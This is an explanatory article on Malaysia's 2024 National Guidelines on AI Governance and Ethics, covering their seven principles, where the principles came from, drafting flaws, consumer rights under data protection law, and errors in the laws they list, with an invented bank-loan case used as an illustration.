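# Malaysia's National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (AIGE)

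## What the guidelines are and how they were made

The National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (AIGE) are the Malaysian government's voluntary guidance on developing and using artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) issued them, and Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof launched them in Putrajaya on 20 September 2024. The guidelines set out seven principles: fairness; reliability, safety and control; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency; accountability; and the pursuit of human benefit and happiness. Separate parts apply these principles to people who use AI, to policymakers, and to the companies that build and supply AI. Malaysia had no dedicated AI law at the time of the launch.

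### What "voluntary" means

The guidelines are voluntary. They create no legal duties or penalties, and no regulator checks whether anyone follows them. In *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics*, MOSTI says it hopes that developers and deployers (organisations that put an AI system to use, whether or not they built it) will adopt the seven principles "alongside existing laws", as a form of self-governance. A company that chose to apply the principles would assess and audit its own systems against them. For outside oversight, MOSTI recommends only a feasibility study on an independent advisory agency.

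Existing laws apply to everyone, whether or not they follow the guidelines. For example, a bank that trains a credit model on its customers' records must comply with the Personal Data Protection Act 2010 (PDPA), Malaysia's data protection law for commercial transactions. MOSTI lists about twenty laws and codes it considers relevant, and adds that the Federal Constitution prevails if it conflicts with any of the principles. The list needs some care because it includes the Consumer Protection Act 1999 twice, as well as the Adoption Act 1952, which is about adopting children.

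The wording on voluntary status is also loose. Section 1.3 refers readers to the preamble for this status, but the preamble does not mention it. The part for end users says that all users "will" voluntarily adopt the guidelines, which reads more like a prediction than an invitation, and many other sentences use "must". This wording does not change the legal position. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2024) read the guidelines as not legally binding but advised that following them would be prudent. The science minister, Chang Lih Kang, described them at the launch as an initial reference for industry, according to The Star's *AIGE to serve as initial reference for industries, AI players*.

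### The AI Roadmap and the source of the seven principles

The principles in the guidelines first appeared in MOSTI's *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025 (AI-RMAP)* (2021), the country's first national AI strategy. MOSTI produced the roadmap with Universiti Teknologi Malaysia (UTM) and the technology industry association PIKOM. The Asia Society says it was drafted between December 2020 and March 2021. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MOSTI National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025* dates its adoption to 1 December 2021, and MOSTI launched it in August 2022.

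AI governance was the first of the Roadmap's six strategies. One planned output was an "AI Code of Ethics & Guideline", and the Roadmap named the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation (MDEC), a government agency, to lead it. MOSTI issued the guidelines itself, with MDEC among the contributors.

The Roadmap covers all seven principles on one page, with a short paragraph for each. Six closely match the principles Microsoft uses for its own AI work. Microsoft's *Identify guiding principles for responsible AI* lists fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The Malaysian version adds "control" to reliability and safety, and otherwise keeps the same headings.

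The overlap extends to the wording. Microsoft explains fairness by saying that AI systems that give guidance on medical treatment, loan applications or employment should give the same advice to "everyone with similar symptoms, financial circumstances, or professional qualifications". The Roadmap uses the same three examples and repeats the quoted phrase word for word. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* dates the six principles to *The Future Computed*, a 2018 book by the company, so they came well before the Roadmap. The Roadmap's fairness paragraph almost certainly comes from Microsoft, and the list of principles as a whole very probably does too.

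The seventh principle, the pursuit of human benefit and happiness, has a local source. In the Roadmap, MOSTI linked it to a National AI Framework that MDEC had proposed. One goal of that framework was to improve people's quality of life by solving their problems.

### International models

MOSTI presents the principles as part of an international consensus and names three main reference points. In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI principles, which consist of five values, such as transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments. On 23 November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which contains ten principles. In February 2024, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) approved its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which offers practical guidance to organisations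 in the region.

MOSTI says the government introduced the seven principles to support the UNESCO Recommendation, but the dates make this doubtful. If the Asia Society is right about the drafting period, the Roadmap was finished about eight months before UNESCO's members adopted the final text. The principles are compatible with the Recommendation but do not derive from it. They also lack some of its content, such as separate principles on proportionality, sustainability, and awareness and literacy. The guidelines do address sustainability elsewhere, where they relate AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

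The fourth section of the guidelines compares seven foreign and international documents: the OECD and UNESCO texts, the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, the British government's AI procurement guidelines, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute in London, and Japan's governance guidelines. The comparison does not show where Malaysia chose to differ, or why, because it has no column for Malaysia's own principles and its row for similarities repeats one sentence for every document.

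### The perception study

To explain why Malaysia needed guidelines, MOSTI relies on a study of how stakeholders saw AI in 2021 and 2022. Large majorities gave negative answers on four points:

- 84% disagreed that AI applications and systems were secure;
- 84% disagreed that there was transparency in protecting users' privacy;
- 92% disagreed that work was under way to review and update AI policies and regulations; and
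- 87% disagreed that there was a dedicated task force or committee for AI initiatives.

MOSTI concluded that many people were worried about the safety of AI, and that responsible AI would help to win their trust.

The one-line account of the method lists 800 respondents in the Klang Valley, the urban area around Kuala Lumpur, and mentions 250 government staff along with industry and associations. It omits how the researchers chose these people, how many refused, and what range of answers they could give. A sample from the country's richest and most urban region also poorly represents Malaysia as a whole.

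A more serious problem is that the four points in the guidelines have almost the same wording as four measures in a 2021 survey in the Roadmap, and the numbers fit together exactly. The survey drew valid answers from 173 organisations (77 companies, 66 government bodies, 24 academic institutions and 6 others) and recorded each one's progress on a list of governance measures as none, initial, partial or full.

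| Measure | Organisations with full implementation (Roadmap survey) | Everyone else | "Disagree" (guidelines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI applications and systems secured | 16.3% | 83.7% | 84% |
| Transparency in protecting users' privacy | 16.3% | 83.7% | 84% |
| AI policies and regulations reviewed and updated | 7.8% | 92.2% | 92% |
| Dedicated task force or committee | 12.8% | 87.2% | 87% |

Four matches of this kind are unlikely to be a coincidence. Somebody probably took the share of organisations that had not fully implemented a measure and relabelled it as the share of people who disagreed with a statement. An organisation that was halfway through securing its AI systems would then count as a respondent who thought AI was insecure, as would any of the 37.6% that had taken no steps, some of which may not have had any AI to secure. A separate study of 800 people could have produced the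 same figures, but MOSTI gives no data that would show it.

If the figures come from the Roadmap survey, they are reasonable evidence that few Malaysian organisations had AI governance in place in 2021, which is a reason to issue guidance, but they don't reveal much about public trust.

### Drafting and launch

MOSTI developed the guidelines through bodies it had set up for the Roadmap. A ministry text in Malaysiakini, a Malaysian news site, describes an AI Governance and Ethics Task Force and a National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee, which oversees the Roadmap's initiatives. In the foreword to the guidelines, the deputy prime minister thanks that committee's working group and names UTM as the academic partner.

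The acknowledgements list nearly fifty people, including a group from UTM near the top, without separating those who drafted from those who advised. The public bodies include the Attorney General's Chambers, the communications regulator, the National Cyber Security Agency and the Department of Personal Data Protection. The businesses include Microsoft, Salesforce, Intel and the state oil company PETRONAS. The Asia Internet Coalition and the US-ASEAN Business Council, which both represent large companies, are also listed. The Federation of Malaysian Consumers Associations (FOMCA) and Khazanah Research Institute, a policy research body, took part too, but businesses and their associations clearly outnumber consumer and public-interest groups. Four of the listed companies (PETRONAS, WISE AI, Anhsin Technology and TIME dotCom) also supplied the case studies of good practice in the part for developers.

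Two pages of MOSTI's published text contain reviewers' comments from the consultation, apparently left in by accident and run together with the text they criticise. One begins "We would appreciate the clarification". Another points out that the meaning of the principles varies between sections, and proposes a single explanation modelled on UNESCO's language. A third argues that business software suppliers "like Salesforce" may not control how customers use their data in AI systems, so responsibility should be divided along the supply chain. The comments are unsigned, but they show that companies used the consultation to argue about who should be accountable, and that nobody gave the text a careful final edit.

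The guidelines were launched in September 2024, later than planned. The page with the perception study still gives March 2024 as the expected launch date, although another page mentions a law gazetted on 26 June 2024. At the launch, MOSTI (2024) described the guidelines as a procedure for the safe use of AI and invited industries to write more specific versions, saying that monitoring works best when it is tailored to the sector.

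### Objectives and structure

The guidelines have five objectives:

- to support the implementation of the Roadmap;
- to facilitate responsible AI according to the seven principles;
- to build trustworthiness in AI;
- to manage the risks of developing and deploying AI; and
- to maximise its benefits for productivity, economic growth and competitiveness.

The first of these had a short life, because the Roadmap's period ended in 2025, about fifteen months after the launch.

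The guidelines have five sections. Section 1 is an introduction. Section 2 describes AI, its ethical problems and the seven principles in general terms. It relates the principles to the Rukun Negara, the five National Principles that Malaysia proclaimed in 1970. Section 3 contains the guidance itself, in three parts. Section 4 is the international comparison, and Section 5 sets out next steps. Eight appendices contain material such as lists of technical standards and a sample code of ethics.

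| Part of Section 3 | Intended readers | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| A | End users: individuals and organisations that use AI products | 36–43 |
| B | Policymakers in government, agencies, organisations and institutions | 46–70 |
| C | Developers, designers, technology providers and suppliers, whom MOSTI calls "sector players" | 72–103 |

MOSTI uses the audience labels broadly. Policymakers include companies that set rules for their own supply chains, and MOSTI gives PETRONAS as an example. End users include banks that use AI to detect fraud as well as people with a virtual assistant on their phone. An organisation that belongs to more than one group needs to read more than one part. The guidelines have no separate part for deployers, although MOSTI addresses the principles to them by name.

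### Revision and the missing chapter on generative AI

MOSTI calls the guidelines a living document that it will regularly review and update, though it gives no date or interval. Updates matter most for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code. The guidelines describe this technology and suggest some ways to protect consumers from its misuse, but MOSTI left government policy on it, including the treatment of intellectual property, to the next version. This was a large omission, since ChatGPT had been available for almost two years when the guidelines were launched.

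No newer version of the guidelines seems to have appeared. In August 2026 the National AI Office's question-and-answer page, *AI Governance & Policy*, still listed them as current guidance, with the same seven principles and no mention of a revision. A Malaysian press release, *MY-AI Standards to Anchor Trusted AI Development and Address Deepfake Risks* (2026), lists other documents in preparation, including an AI action plan for 2026 to 2030, an AI Governance Bill and a National AI Code of Ethics.

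### Which ministry does what

Responsibility for AI policy has partly moved away from MOSTI since it began this work. Under the Roadmap, the government's top body on AI was to be a coordination unit that answered to the science minister. In 2024 the government approved a National AI Office (NAIO), but placed it under the newer Ministry of Digital. Mohd Sharef's *Advancing with AI at the fore* describes NAIO's job as strengthening AI capabilities, promoting cooperation between sectors and using AI to improve public services.

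MOSTI remains the issuer of the guidelines, but the Ministry of Digital leads on the law. NAIO issued the consultation paper on the proposed AI Governance Bill in July 2026. The Ministry of Digital is also responsible for the department that enforces the PDPA, and it has its own guidelines for AI in the public sector. Marketing-Interactive's *Malaysia launches AI adaptation guidelines* reported that the ministry's National Digital Department developed these with MDEC. A government agency that wants to use AI therefore has guidance from two ministries to consider.

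The split between MOSTI and the Ministry of Digital is not very sharp. The acknowledgements list both ministries at the top, and the Minister of Digital, Gobind Singh Deo, attended the launch. The National AI Office (NAIO) has since published a *Practical Guide* for public and private organisations, which starts from the seven principles.

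## The seven principles and what each one requires

MOSTI defines the seven principles in section 2.7.3 of the guidelines, with a few sentences for each. An invented case helps show what they would require in practice. Aisyah, a 24-year-old who runs a small shop, asks a bank for a loan. The bank enters her details into an AI credit-scoring system, bought from a software vendor, to estimate how likely she is to repay. Her score falls below the bank's cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan.

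### Fairness and inclusiveness

Fairness means designing AI to avoid bias or discrimination against its "target users". Read literally, this would protect the bank, which uses the scoring system, but not Aisyah. MOSTI presumably meant to protect people like her too, since it also wants "all stakeholders" to be able to take part.

Developers should also avoid one-size-fits-all approaches and address a wide range of factors, such as age, gender, religion and ethnicity. The wording doesn't specify whether developers should use these factors as inputs or only check the system's results against them. For credit scores, only checking the results makes more sense, because a system that lowered people's scores based on their religion would discriminate.

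MOSTI names demographic parity in Appendix 7 as a possible measure of fairness. This measure compares outcomes between groups. Suppose 100 people over 30 and 100 people under 30 apply to a bank for loans, and the bank approves 60 of the older applicants and 45 of the younger ones. The gap is 15 percentage points. The guidelines set no threshold for an acceptable gap.

The gap alone does not prove discrimination. If 60 of the older applicants and 45 of the younger ones would repay, a perfectly accurate system would produce this result. The bank could then close the gap only by refusing older people who would repay or by lending to younger people who would not. But if 60 people in each group would repay, the same gap means the bank is turning away at least 15 creditworthy young applicants.

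MOSTI also lists "calibration metrics" without explaining them. These usually test whether a given score means the same chance of repayment in every group. The perfectly accurate system would pass that test and still fail demographic parity. The guidelines give no advice on which measure should count for more.

The vendor should train the system on data that represents the people it will score. The bank should check approval rates among its own applicants, who may differ from the people in the vendor's data.

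Inclusiveness is about who can benefit from AI, whereas fairness is about how a system treats the people it assesses. MOSTI wants AI to benefit everyone and to avoid unequal access, and it gives three ways to achieve this:

- using inclusive development techniques;
- developing tools that are sensitive to the needs of vulnerable groups; and
- making sure that AI developers and decision-makers are a diverse group.

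MOSTI's example of inclusiveness is rice farmers in the northern state of Kedah, who may have little interest in AI but could use it to choose better seeds. A bank lending to these farmers would need both fairness and inclusiveness. A scoring system that relies on salary slips and card payments might treat everyone with such records evenly, yet be unable to score a farmer who earns cash after each harvest. If the bank turned him away before scoring him, he would never appear in its approval rates, and the system could pass a fairness test while excluding him. To be inclusive, the vendor could design the system to accept other evidence of income, and the bank could let staff assess people the system cannot score.

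### Reliability, safety and control

MOSTI asks for robust testing so that systems work consistently in both normal and unexpected conditions. The systems should also be "fail-safe by default", meaning they go into a safe state when something breaks.

In lending, the safe state is not obvious. If the scoring system loses its connection to Aisyah's credit records, automatically refusing her application would protect the bank's money but harm her. Passing it to a loan officer would be safer for both. The vendor would need to build this handover into the system, and the bank would need staff available to review the application.

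The "control" part of the principle requires autonomous systems to have safeguards that give humans ultimate control, so that somebody can override or stop a system even if nobody approves each of its actions. MOSTI says this matters particularly in high-risk uses, such as autonomous vehicles, military applications and situations where human life is at stake. It does not mention lending, although a refused loan can do serious harm.

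### Privacy and security

Under the privacy and security principle, developers should obtain consent where necessary before they use or disclose personal data, and should protect the data throughout the AI system's life. They must not use the data against people in unlawful or discriminatory ways. Malaysia's science ministry, MOSTI, also recommends privacy by design and security by design, which mean building protections into the system from the start.

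The definition overlaps with the previous principle because, under both, systems should "perform as intended". In practice, reliability mainly concerns breakdowns and errors, while security concerns people who try to break in.

Aisyah's bank would need a proper basis for giving her records to the vendor. If the vendor kept them to improve the product it sells to other banks, that would be a new purpose, and MOSTI lists reusing data for new purposes as an example of an ethical problem. The PDPA also requires accurate data and gives people access to their own records. Aisyah might use that access to discover that the bank had recorded her shop's income wrongly, but she would not learn how the system had used her data.

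### Transparency and accountability

That information falls under transparency. MOSTI wants developers to be able to explain both the technical process and the human decisions connected with it, which in this case include the bank's choice of cut-off. The principle applies mainly where AI is part of a decision-making process, and it covers five matters:

- the fact that an AI system is involved in the decision;
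- the system's intended purpose;
- the training data, including any historical and social biases in it and the checks on its quality;
- the maintenance and assessment of the system; and
- the ability to challenge its decisions.

The bank could tell Aisyah about the first two and offer her a way to appeal, but it would depend on the vendor for the training data and much of the maintenance.

None of the five disclosures gives the reason for a particular decision. This gap is surprising because MOSTI's examples of ethical problems include customers who demand the reasoning behind an algorithm's refusal of credit. Aisyah could receive all five disclosures and still not know whether her age, her income or a late phone bill had counted against her. *Leading Regional AI Governance* (Naidu and kristin, 2025), a policy paper from Malaysian civil society groups, argues that ministries and agencies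 should have to disclose whether a decision was automated and which key factors drove it. The same rule would be useful for banks.

Accountability determines who must answer for an AI system's results. A bank that was completely open about a faulty score but refused to correct it would be transparent but not accountable. MOSTI makes "developers, owners of AI models, and AI actors" accountable for the success or failure of an AI system. The National AI Office defines an AI actor as anyone with a direct or indirect role in at least one stage of a system's life. This definition covers both the bank and the vendor but does not divide responsibility between them.

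MOSTI also says that, to avoid harm, designers should consider the system's purpose, the technology's capability, its quality and reliability, and "sensitive users", a term it does not explain. In lending, the term could reasonably include people already in financial difficulty.

### Human benefit and human oversight

Under the seventh principle, which is the broadest, AI should respect human-centred values, improve the quality of life and increase happiness, and nobody should use it to make decisions for malicious purposes. These aims give the bank little to test, since it could argue that careful lending benefits society whatever happens to Aisyah.

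In the useful part of the definition, MOSTI describes three arrangements for human oversight. The definitions closely follow the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines.

| Form of oversight | Definition | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | People can intervene in every decision cycle | A loan officer reviews each score before the bank replies |
| Human-on-the-loop | People can intervene during design, and they monitor the system in operation | Staff help to set up the system, watch approval rates and investigate unusual results |
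| Human-in-command | People oversee the system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it | Managers decide whether to use scores for small business loans at all |

The bank could combine all three. MOSTI does not match them to levels of risk here, so the bank would have to decide how much review a refused loan deserves. Individual review costs the most, but it gives Aisyah the best chance of having a mistake corrected if the officer has the time and authority to disagree with the score. Monitoring may reveal a pattern across thousands of applications, but it could easily miss a single error in her file.

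### The Constitution, the Rukun Negara and Islam

Section 2.6 of the guidelines bases the principles on Malaysian values, starting with the Federal Constitution. MOSTI argues that a country's constitution contains its core values and that any ethical framework must be consistent with them. It quotes Article 4(1), which makes the Constitution the supreme law and invalidates later laws that conflict with it. The explicit rule that the Constitution prevails over the seven principles comes later, in Part B. Since the guidelines are not law, that rule is best understood as MOSTI's own instruction on how to read them.

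MOSTI emphasises the Constitution's commitment to equality and non-discrimination but does not discuss Article 153, which protects the special position of the Malays and the natives of Sabah and Sarawak and allows quotas in areas such as public scholarships. A government system that applied such a quota could show a gap in demographic parity between ethnic groups. This is probably the clearest case where the Constitution's precedence would matter.

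MOSTI then connects AI to the five principles of the Rukun Negara, taking two of them together:

| Rukun Negara | Linked value | What it involves for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in God | Fairness | Respecting different religious perspectives and preventing bias based on belief |
| Loyalty to King and Country | Transparency | Accountability and public trust, along with national security |
| Supremacy of the Constitution; Rule of Law | Safety, inclusivity and human control | Respecting fundamental liberties and keeping humans in control |
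| Courtesy and Morality | Human dignity | Protecting privacy and using AI for social good |

Some of these links are stronger than others. Religious bias is a risk for AI in a country with several large faiths, so naming it makes sense. The link between loyalty to the King and transparency is harder to follow. The same row also includes national security, which is a common reason for keeping information secret. At the launch, the deputy prime minister stressed the Rukun Negara's role in promoting unity (The Edge Malaysia, 2024).

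The Islamic perspective takes up one page. MOSTI describes humans as *khalifah*, or stewards, who are responsible for making ethical use of the resources God has provided. On this view, Islam accepts technological progress, including AI, within ethical limits. MOSTI says humans should keep authority over AI systems, which should support social justice and add to human abilities instead of replacing them. It concludes that the seven principles are in line with Islamic practice. It cites no religious text or scholar, and mentions the beliefs of "Muslim participants" without saying what they took part in.

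Compared with the international models, section 2.6 mainly adds reasons for Malaysians to accept the principles. The OECD and UNESCO texts appeal to human rights and democratic values that all countries are supposed to share. MOSTI refers to human rights too, but it also draws on Malaysia's own law, national philosophy and majority religion. This may well make the principles more persuasive to Malaysian officials and companies, but it adds few new duties. Aisyah's bank would do much the same under the OECD's principles on fairness, transparency and accountability.

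In one of the comments left in the text, a reviewer asks how "these additional values", probably meaning this material, will interact with the seven principles. The guidelines do not explain this, apart from the rule about the Constitution.

### Inconsistencies in the text

MOSTI says in section 2.7.1 that it will develop operational definitions of the principles as AI adoption progresses. These would turn a word like "fair" into a criterion an organisation could check. Part A nevertheless refers readers to section 2.7.3 for the definition of each principle, while Part B says definitions "must be established" and compared with those in existing laws. The definitions in section 2.7.3 are therefore best treated as provisional.

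The guidelines also contain some plain mistakes. Section 2.7.1 calls transparency the seventh principle, although it is the fifth in section 2.7.3 and in Parts A, B and C. The definition of accountability requires compliance with "AI Acts", but Malaysia did not have one. Only an organisation covered by a foreign act, such as a vendor that also sold its system in Europe, would have one to comply with.

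A more confusing sentence in Part B says that the principle of privacy and security "should not be enacted under Responsible AI". The sentences before it explain that AI systems are computing systems and that existing privacy and security rules cover them, so this may mean that Malaysia does not need a separate privacy law for AI. But the same paragraph begins by telling policymakers to strengthen data protection laws, so a policymaker could cite the paragraph in support of either position.

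The meaning of a principle can also change from one part to another, as these two examples show:

| Where | Transparency | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2.7.3 | Explaining AI systems and the related human decisions | Answering for a system's success or failure |
| Part A (end users) | Showing what a company does with personal data | Assigning responsibility during design and deployment |
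| Part B (policymakers) | Requiring organisations to explain algorithms and disclose data sources | Creating a legal framework that assigns responsibility |
| Part C (sector players) | Explaining a system's capabilities, limits and possible biases | Taking responsibility for harm and providing redress |

Some of this variation is sensible because a regulator and a software company have different jobs, but the version of transparency for end users is much narrower than the others. The guidelines also place the right to contest a decision under fairness in section 2.7.1, transparency in section 2.7.3 and accountability in Part C. Aisyah's bank would have a reason to offer her an appeal under any of the three, but it might struggle to decide which team should handle it.

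One of the leftover reviewers' comments, on page 26, makes much the same criticism, and page 25 has a shorter version written as if it were part of the guidelines. Two university-hosted copies suggest how this happened. In the less polished one, on a Universiti Pendidikan Sultan Idris website, MOSTI's text contains the words "This may lead toA suggested revision is", and the end of the interrupted sentence appears separately below. Somebody evidently pasted one sentence into the middle of another. The copy at Canterbury Christ Church University in England includes the missing space and has a lowercase "a", so an editor seems to have tidied the text without realising it was a reviewer's comment.

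### Dividing responsibility for a bought-in system

The leftover passage about suppliers "like Salesforce" argues that each party's duties should be proportionate to the risk and depend on its role and its control over data and context. Suppliers often sell general tools for low-risk purposes, and their customers decide what data to enter, how to configure the tool and what to do with the results. The passage also notes that a responsibly built model can produce bad results if a customer gives it biased data.

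This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility for the refusal of Aisyah's application. If the bank entered the wrong income or chose an unusually high cut-off, the vendor could not have prevented it and might never know. The bank, in turn, may have no way to find out if the vendor trained the system on data with very few young shop owners. Making both companies equally responsible for everything would give each less reason to fix the part it controls.

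The argument also suits suppliers, and Salesforce was among the contributors to the guidelines. Control over data is only one kind of control. The vendor knows how the model works and the bank may not, so the vendor should have a duty to test the model and share what it knows. Naidu and kristin describe what happens without such a duty in government agencies, where many vendor tools are "black boxes" whose buyers see only the outputs, and the people affected cannot challenge the decisions. A bank could easily be in the same position.

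MOSTI provides some of what the two companies would need. To help organisations that do not build their own AI, Part C recommends providing information on where the data came from, how the model was trained and how it is expected to behave. Organisations following the sample code of ethics in Appendix 8 would require vendors to apply the guidelines before buying a system from them. The code also advises extra care when a system's decisions are hard to explain. With these terms in the contract, the bank could check the vendor's work and give Aisyah a better answer.

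The Guidelines still do not establish who owes Aisyah a remedy. MOSTI says that their three parts create "a clear shared responsibility framework", but they contain no rule for dividing responsibility when a failure involves two parties. This problem was known in the region, and ASEAN (2024) called for guidance on developing such a framework for generative AI. The National AI Office has since made the roles clearer by listing deployers separately from developers and end users. Aisyah's bank is plainly a deployer. It made the decision and dealt with her directly, so it is the natural place for her to complain. It could then recover its costs from the vendor if the fault lay in the model.

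### The case for flexible definitions

MOSTI defends its loose definitions by saying that it expects them to change as AI and international standards develop, and that each group may interpret the principles according to its own sector. The National AI Office also says its definitions are "meant to be broad".

There is a strong argument for letting sectors measure fairness differently. A bank might compare approval rates across groups. A hospital that uses AI to detect a disease should check that the system is equally accurate for every group rather than aim for equal diagnosis rates, because the disease may be more common in one group. A single national threshold for demographic parity would therefore suit the hospital badly. Industry bodies have also started to write their own versions of the principles. PIKOM's *AI Ethics & Governance 2025* (2025) defines fairness as ensuring that AI systems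 "operate without bias", which is stricter than MOSTI's request to design systems to avoid bias.

Flexibility does not justify the contradictions, such as placing transparency both fifth and seventh, or saying that policymakers should strengthen a privacy principle but also not enact it. It also does not help an organisation that wants to act now. More than a year after the launch, Naidu and kristin wrote that Malaysia's framework offered broad ethical principles but urgently needed "operational assurances". Without a more specific rule for lending, Aisyah's bank would have to choose its own measure of fairness, acceptable gap and appeals process.

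## What the guidelines ask of users, policymakers and developers

MOSTI assigns responsibilities by role, so one organisation can be an end user, a policymaker and a sector player at once. All three parts of the guidance apply to PETRONAS, for example, because it sets AI rules for its supply chain, builds a data platform and has staff who use that platform.

The guidelines describe the three groups inconsistently. On one page, the ministry says the groups may not cover everyone, that they can be "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive" (everybody belongs to exactly one), and that one body can hold several roles. The last description is the most useful, because an organisation such as PETRONAS could work out its role for a particular system and read the matching part.

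### Part A: advice for end users

Part A lists eight dos and eight don'ts for users. The dos include working out what problem they want AI to solve, protecting their personal data and keeping their skills up to date. The don'ts include relying solely on AI, trusting unreliable sources and adopting AI because it is fashionable.

Much of this advice suits a company better than a person using a chatbot. The guidelines ask users, for example, to carry out impact assessments for future investment and to comply with the regulations in their "industry and region". The user list seems to be adapted from a very similar one for businesses in Part C. The business list describes AI as involving "change management, process redesign" and a cultural shift, where the user list has a change of lifestyle. Two of the dos, accepting AI's benefits and investing in it, promote the technology without making anyone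 safer. The user list has no advice on how to check a chatbot's answer, which many users would probably find more helpful.

### Consumer rights and current law

Part A also lists seven rights for consumers:

- to know when an algorithm uses their data to make offers or decisions, or passes it to third parties;
- to object and receive an explanation;
- to have their personal data deleted;
- to deal with a human instead of AI;
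- to receive redress and compensation for damage;
- to seek redress in court as a group; and
- to complain to a supervisory authority or take legal action.

The list also includes a request that developers and deployers set up systems that make these rights available. Its introductory line, "Strongly advocates the following consumer rights", has no subject, so it is unclear who is advocating them. In the foreword, the deputy prime minister tells policymakers to pass laws using several of these rights, which suggests he did not think existing law was enough.

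The most relevant law is the PDPA. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Malaysia Charts Its Digital Course* says both houses of Parliament passed amendments to it in July 2024, although the guidelines, launched two months later, still describe the Act as under review. The *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act 2024* received royal assent on 9 October 2024, and its changes took effect in stages during 2025.

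Companies must now report data breaches, and many must appoint a data protection officer. People also gained a right to move their data between companies. Data Protection Report's *New horizons in data protection* (2025) notes that this right depends on technical feasibility and compatible data formats. According to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Malaysia*, the amendments took up only five of the 22 issues in a 2020 consultation.

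The amended Act still has no specific rules on automated decisions, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *Launch of Personal Data Protection Guideline for Automated Decision-Making and Profiling* explains. The Personal Data Protection Commissioner issued a guideline on them on 30 April 2026. It covers decisions that affect people's legal rights or significantly affect their lives, such as whether they can get credit. This table compares the consumer rights with the law and the new guideline:

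| Right | Current support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The PDPA requires a notice about data use, and the 2026 guideline says it should mention automated decisions | Largely supported |
| Objection | People can withdraw consent in writing, and the company must then stop processing their data | Partly supported |
| Explanation | The notice should give reasons for using automated decisions, but need not reveal trade secrets | Weakly supported |
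| Deletion | Companies must not keep data longer than necessary, but people have no general right to deletion on request | Partly supported |
| Dealing with a human | The 2026 guideline recommends human review | Aspiration |
| Redress and compensation | General consumer, contract or negligence law may help, but the 2024 amendments added no right to compensation | Mostly an aspiration for AI |
| Collective redress | The 2024 amendments added no group claim | Aspiration under the PDPA |
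| Complaint to an authority | The data protection department accepts complaints | Supported for personal data |

Withdrawing consent gives a person less protection than objecting to an automated decision. A person who withdraws consent can stop a lender from processing her data, but this does not entitle her to a decision by a human, and she may lose the application. The notice is also limited, because a company can write one for all its customers and need not explain any particular decision.

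Rajah & Tann Asia list human review, and not using AI as the only basis for a decision, among the best practices that companies "may wish to consider" under the 2026 guideline, so a customer could not insist on either. The Star's *JPDP rolls out new guidelines to strengthen data protection, including AI use* (2026) quotes an official saying at the launch that the guideline "ensures that we retain human elements" where AI is used in decisions, which overstates its effect.

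The complaint right is easier to use. Recording Law's *Malaysia Data Privacy Laws* (2026) says people can complain online or in writing, and that the Commissioner can also investigate without a complaint. But the PDPA does not apply to government agencies, as LexBlog's *Malaysia JPDP publishes guidelines on DPIA privacy by design* (2026) notes. If an agency's AI system rejected someone's welfare application, that person could not use the PDPA even for the rights it supports best.

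### Part B: a governance system for policymakers

Suppose a company runs several shopping centres and wants its camera suppliers and tenants to follow the same AI rules. MOSTI would treat it as a policymaker, and Part B recommends a governance system with five components:

| Component | What it involves | At the shopping centres |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Aligning the system with existing legislation | Checking whether the cameras comply with the PDPA |
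| Standards | Setting technical and ethical standards based on the seven principles | Setting a minimum accuracy for the cameras |
| Coordination | Defining who is responsible for what | Naming a manager who approves new uses of the cameras |
| Control | Auditing and reviewing AI projects | Checking that suppliers delete footage on time |
| Monitoring | Measuring performance and impact | Counting how often the cameras misidentify people |

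This structure is sensible, but the company would have to provide most of the content. The advice on standards is circular because policymakers are to refine the seven principles into a standard that aligns with those principles. Appendix 4 is more helpful because it lists 24 international standards. The closest match is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems for AI.

The guidelines also include a sample checklist with measures for each principle. For fairness, policymakers should require audits of training data and algorithms, and protect whistleblowers. For accountability, they should require logs that show who accessed a system and what they changed. A company could adopt these measures quite easily.

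Other entries are less useful. The reliability and privacy rows are identical and both cover cybersecurity, so the privacy row omits consent and limits on collecting data. Only a government could carry out several of the measures, such as setting up regulatory bodies. Under human benefit and happiness, the checklist includes "an autonomous system to determine human rights and well being". Read literally, this would let a machine decide what rights people have, which conflicts with the principle of human control. It may be a drafting error, meant to describe a system that monitors effects on people's rights.

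### The table of existing laws

To help with the legal component, Part B lists existing laws, and Appendix 3 matches some of them to the seven principles. At least three entries in Part B are wrong or out of date.

The "Corruption Act 1997" is presumably the Anti-Corruption Act 1997. The Malaysian Anti-Corruption Commission Act, which is also listed, replaced it in 2009.

The guidelines refer to the "Woman and Girls Protection Act 1973", a slightly incorrect title for a law that had been out of force for more than twenty years when the guidelines were launched. The cover of the official reprint, the Commissioner of Law Revision's *Women and Girls Protection Act 1973* (2006), states that the Child Act 2001 repealed the Act.

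The "Social Inclusion Act 2014" was never enacted. An opposition MP, Michael Jeyakumar, submitted a motion to table it as a private member's bill in February 2014, as a supporter of the bill wrote in Malay Mail (2014). It would have created a commission to monitor anti-poverty policies. The responsible minister told Parliament that the Act was "not needed and will not be considered", according to an opposition party's statement, DAP Malaysia's *The Social Inclusion Commission can play a role in monitoring anti-poverty policies*. The Speaker rejected the bill, and campaigners were still asking for it to be revived four years later, as Free Malaysia Today's *Activist group calls for anti-poverty law* (2018) reported.

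This last mistake matters most because the "Social Inclusion Act 2014" is the only law that Appendix 3 lists in support of the principle of inclusiveness.

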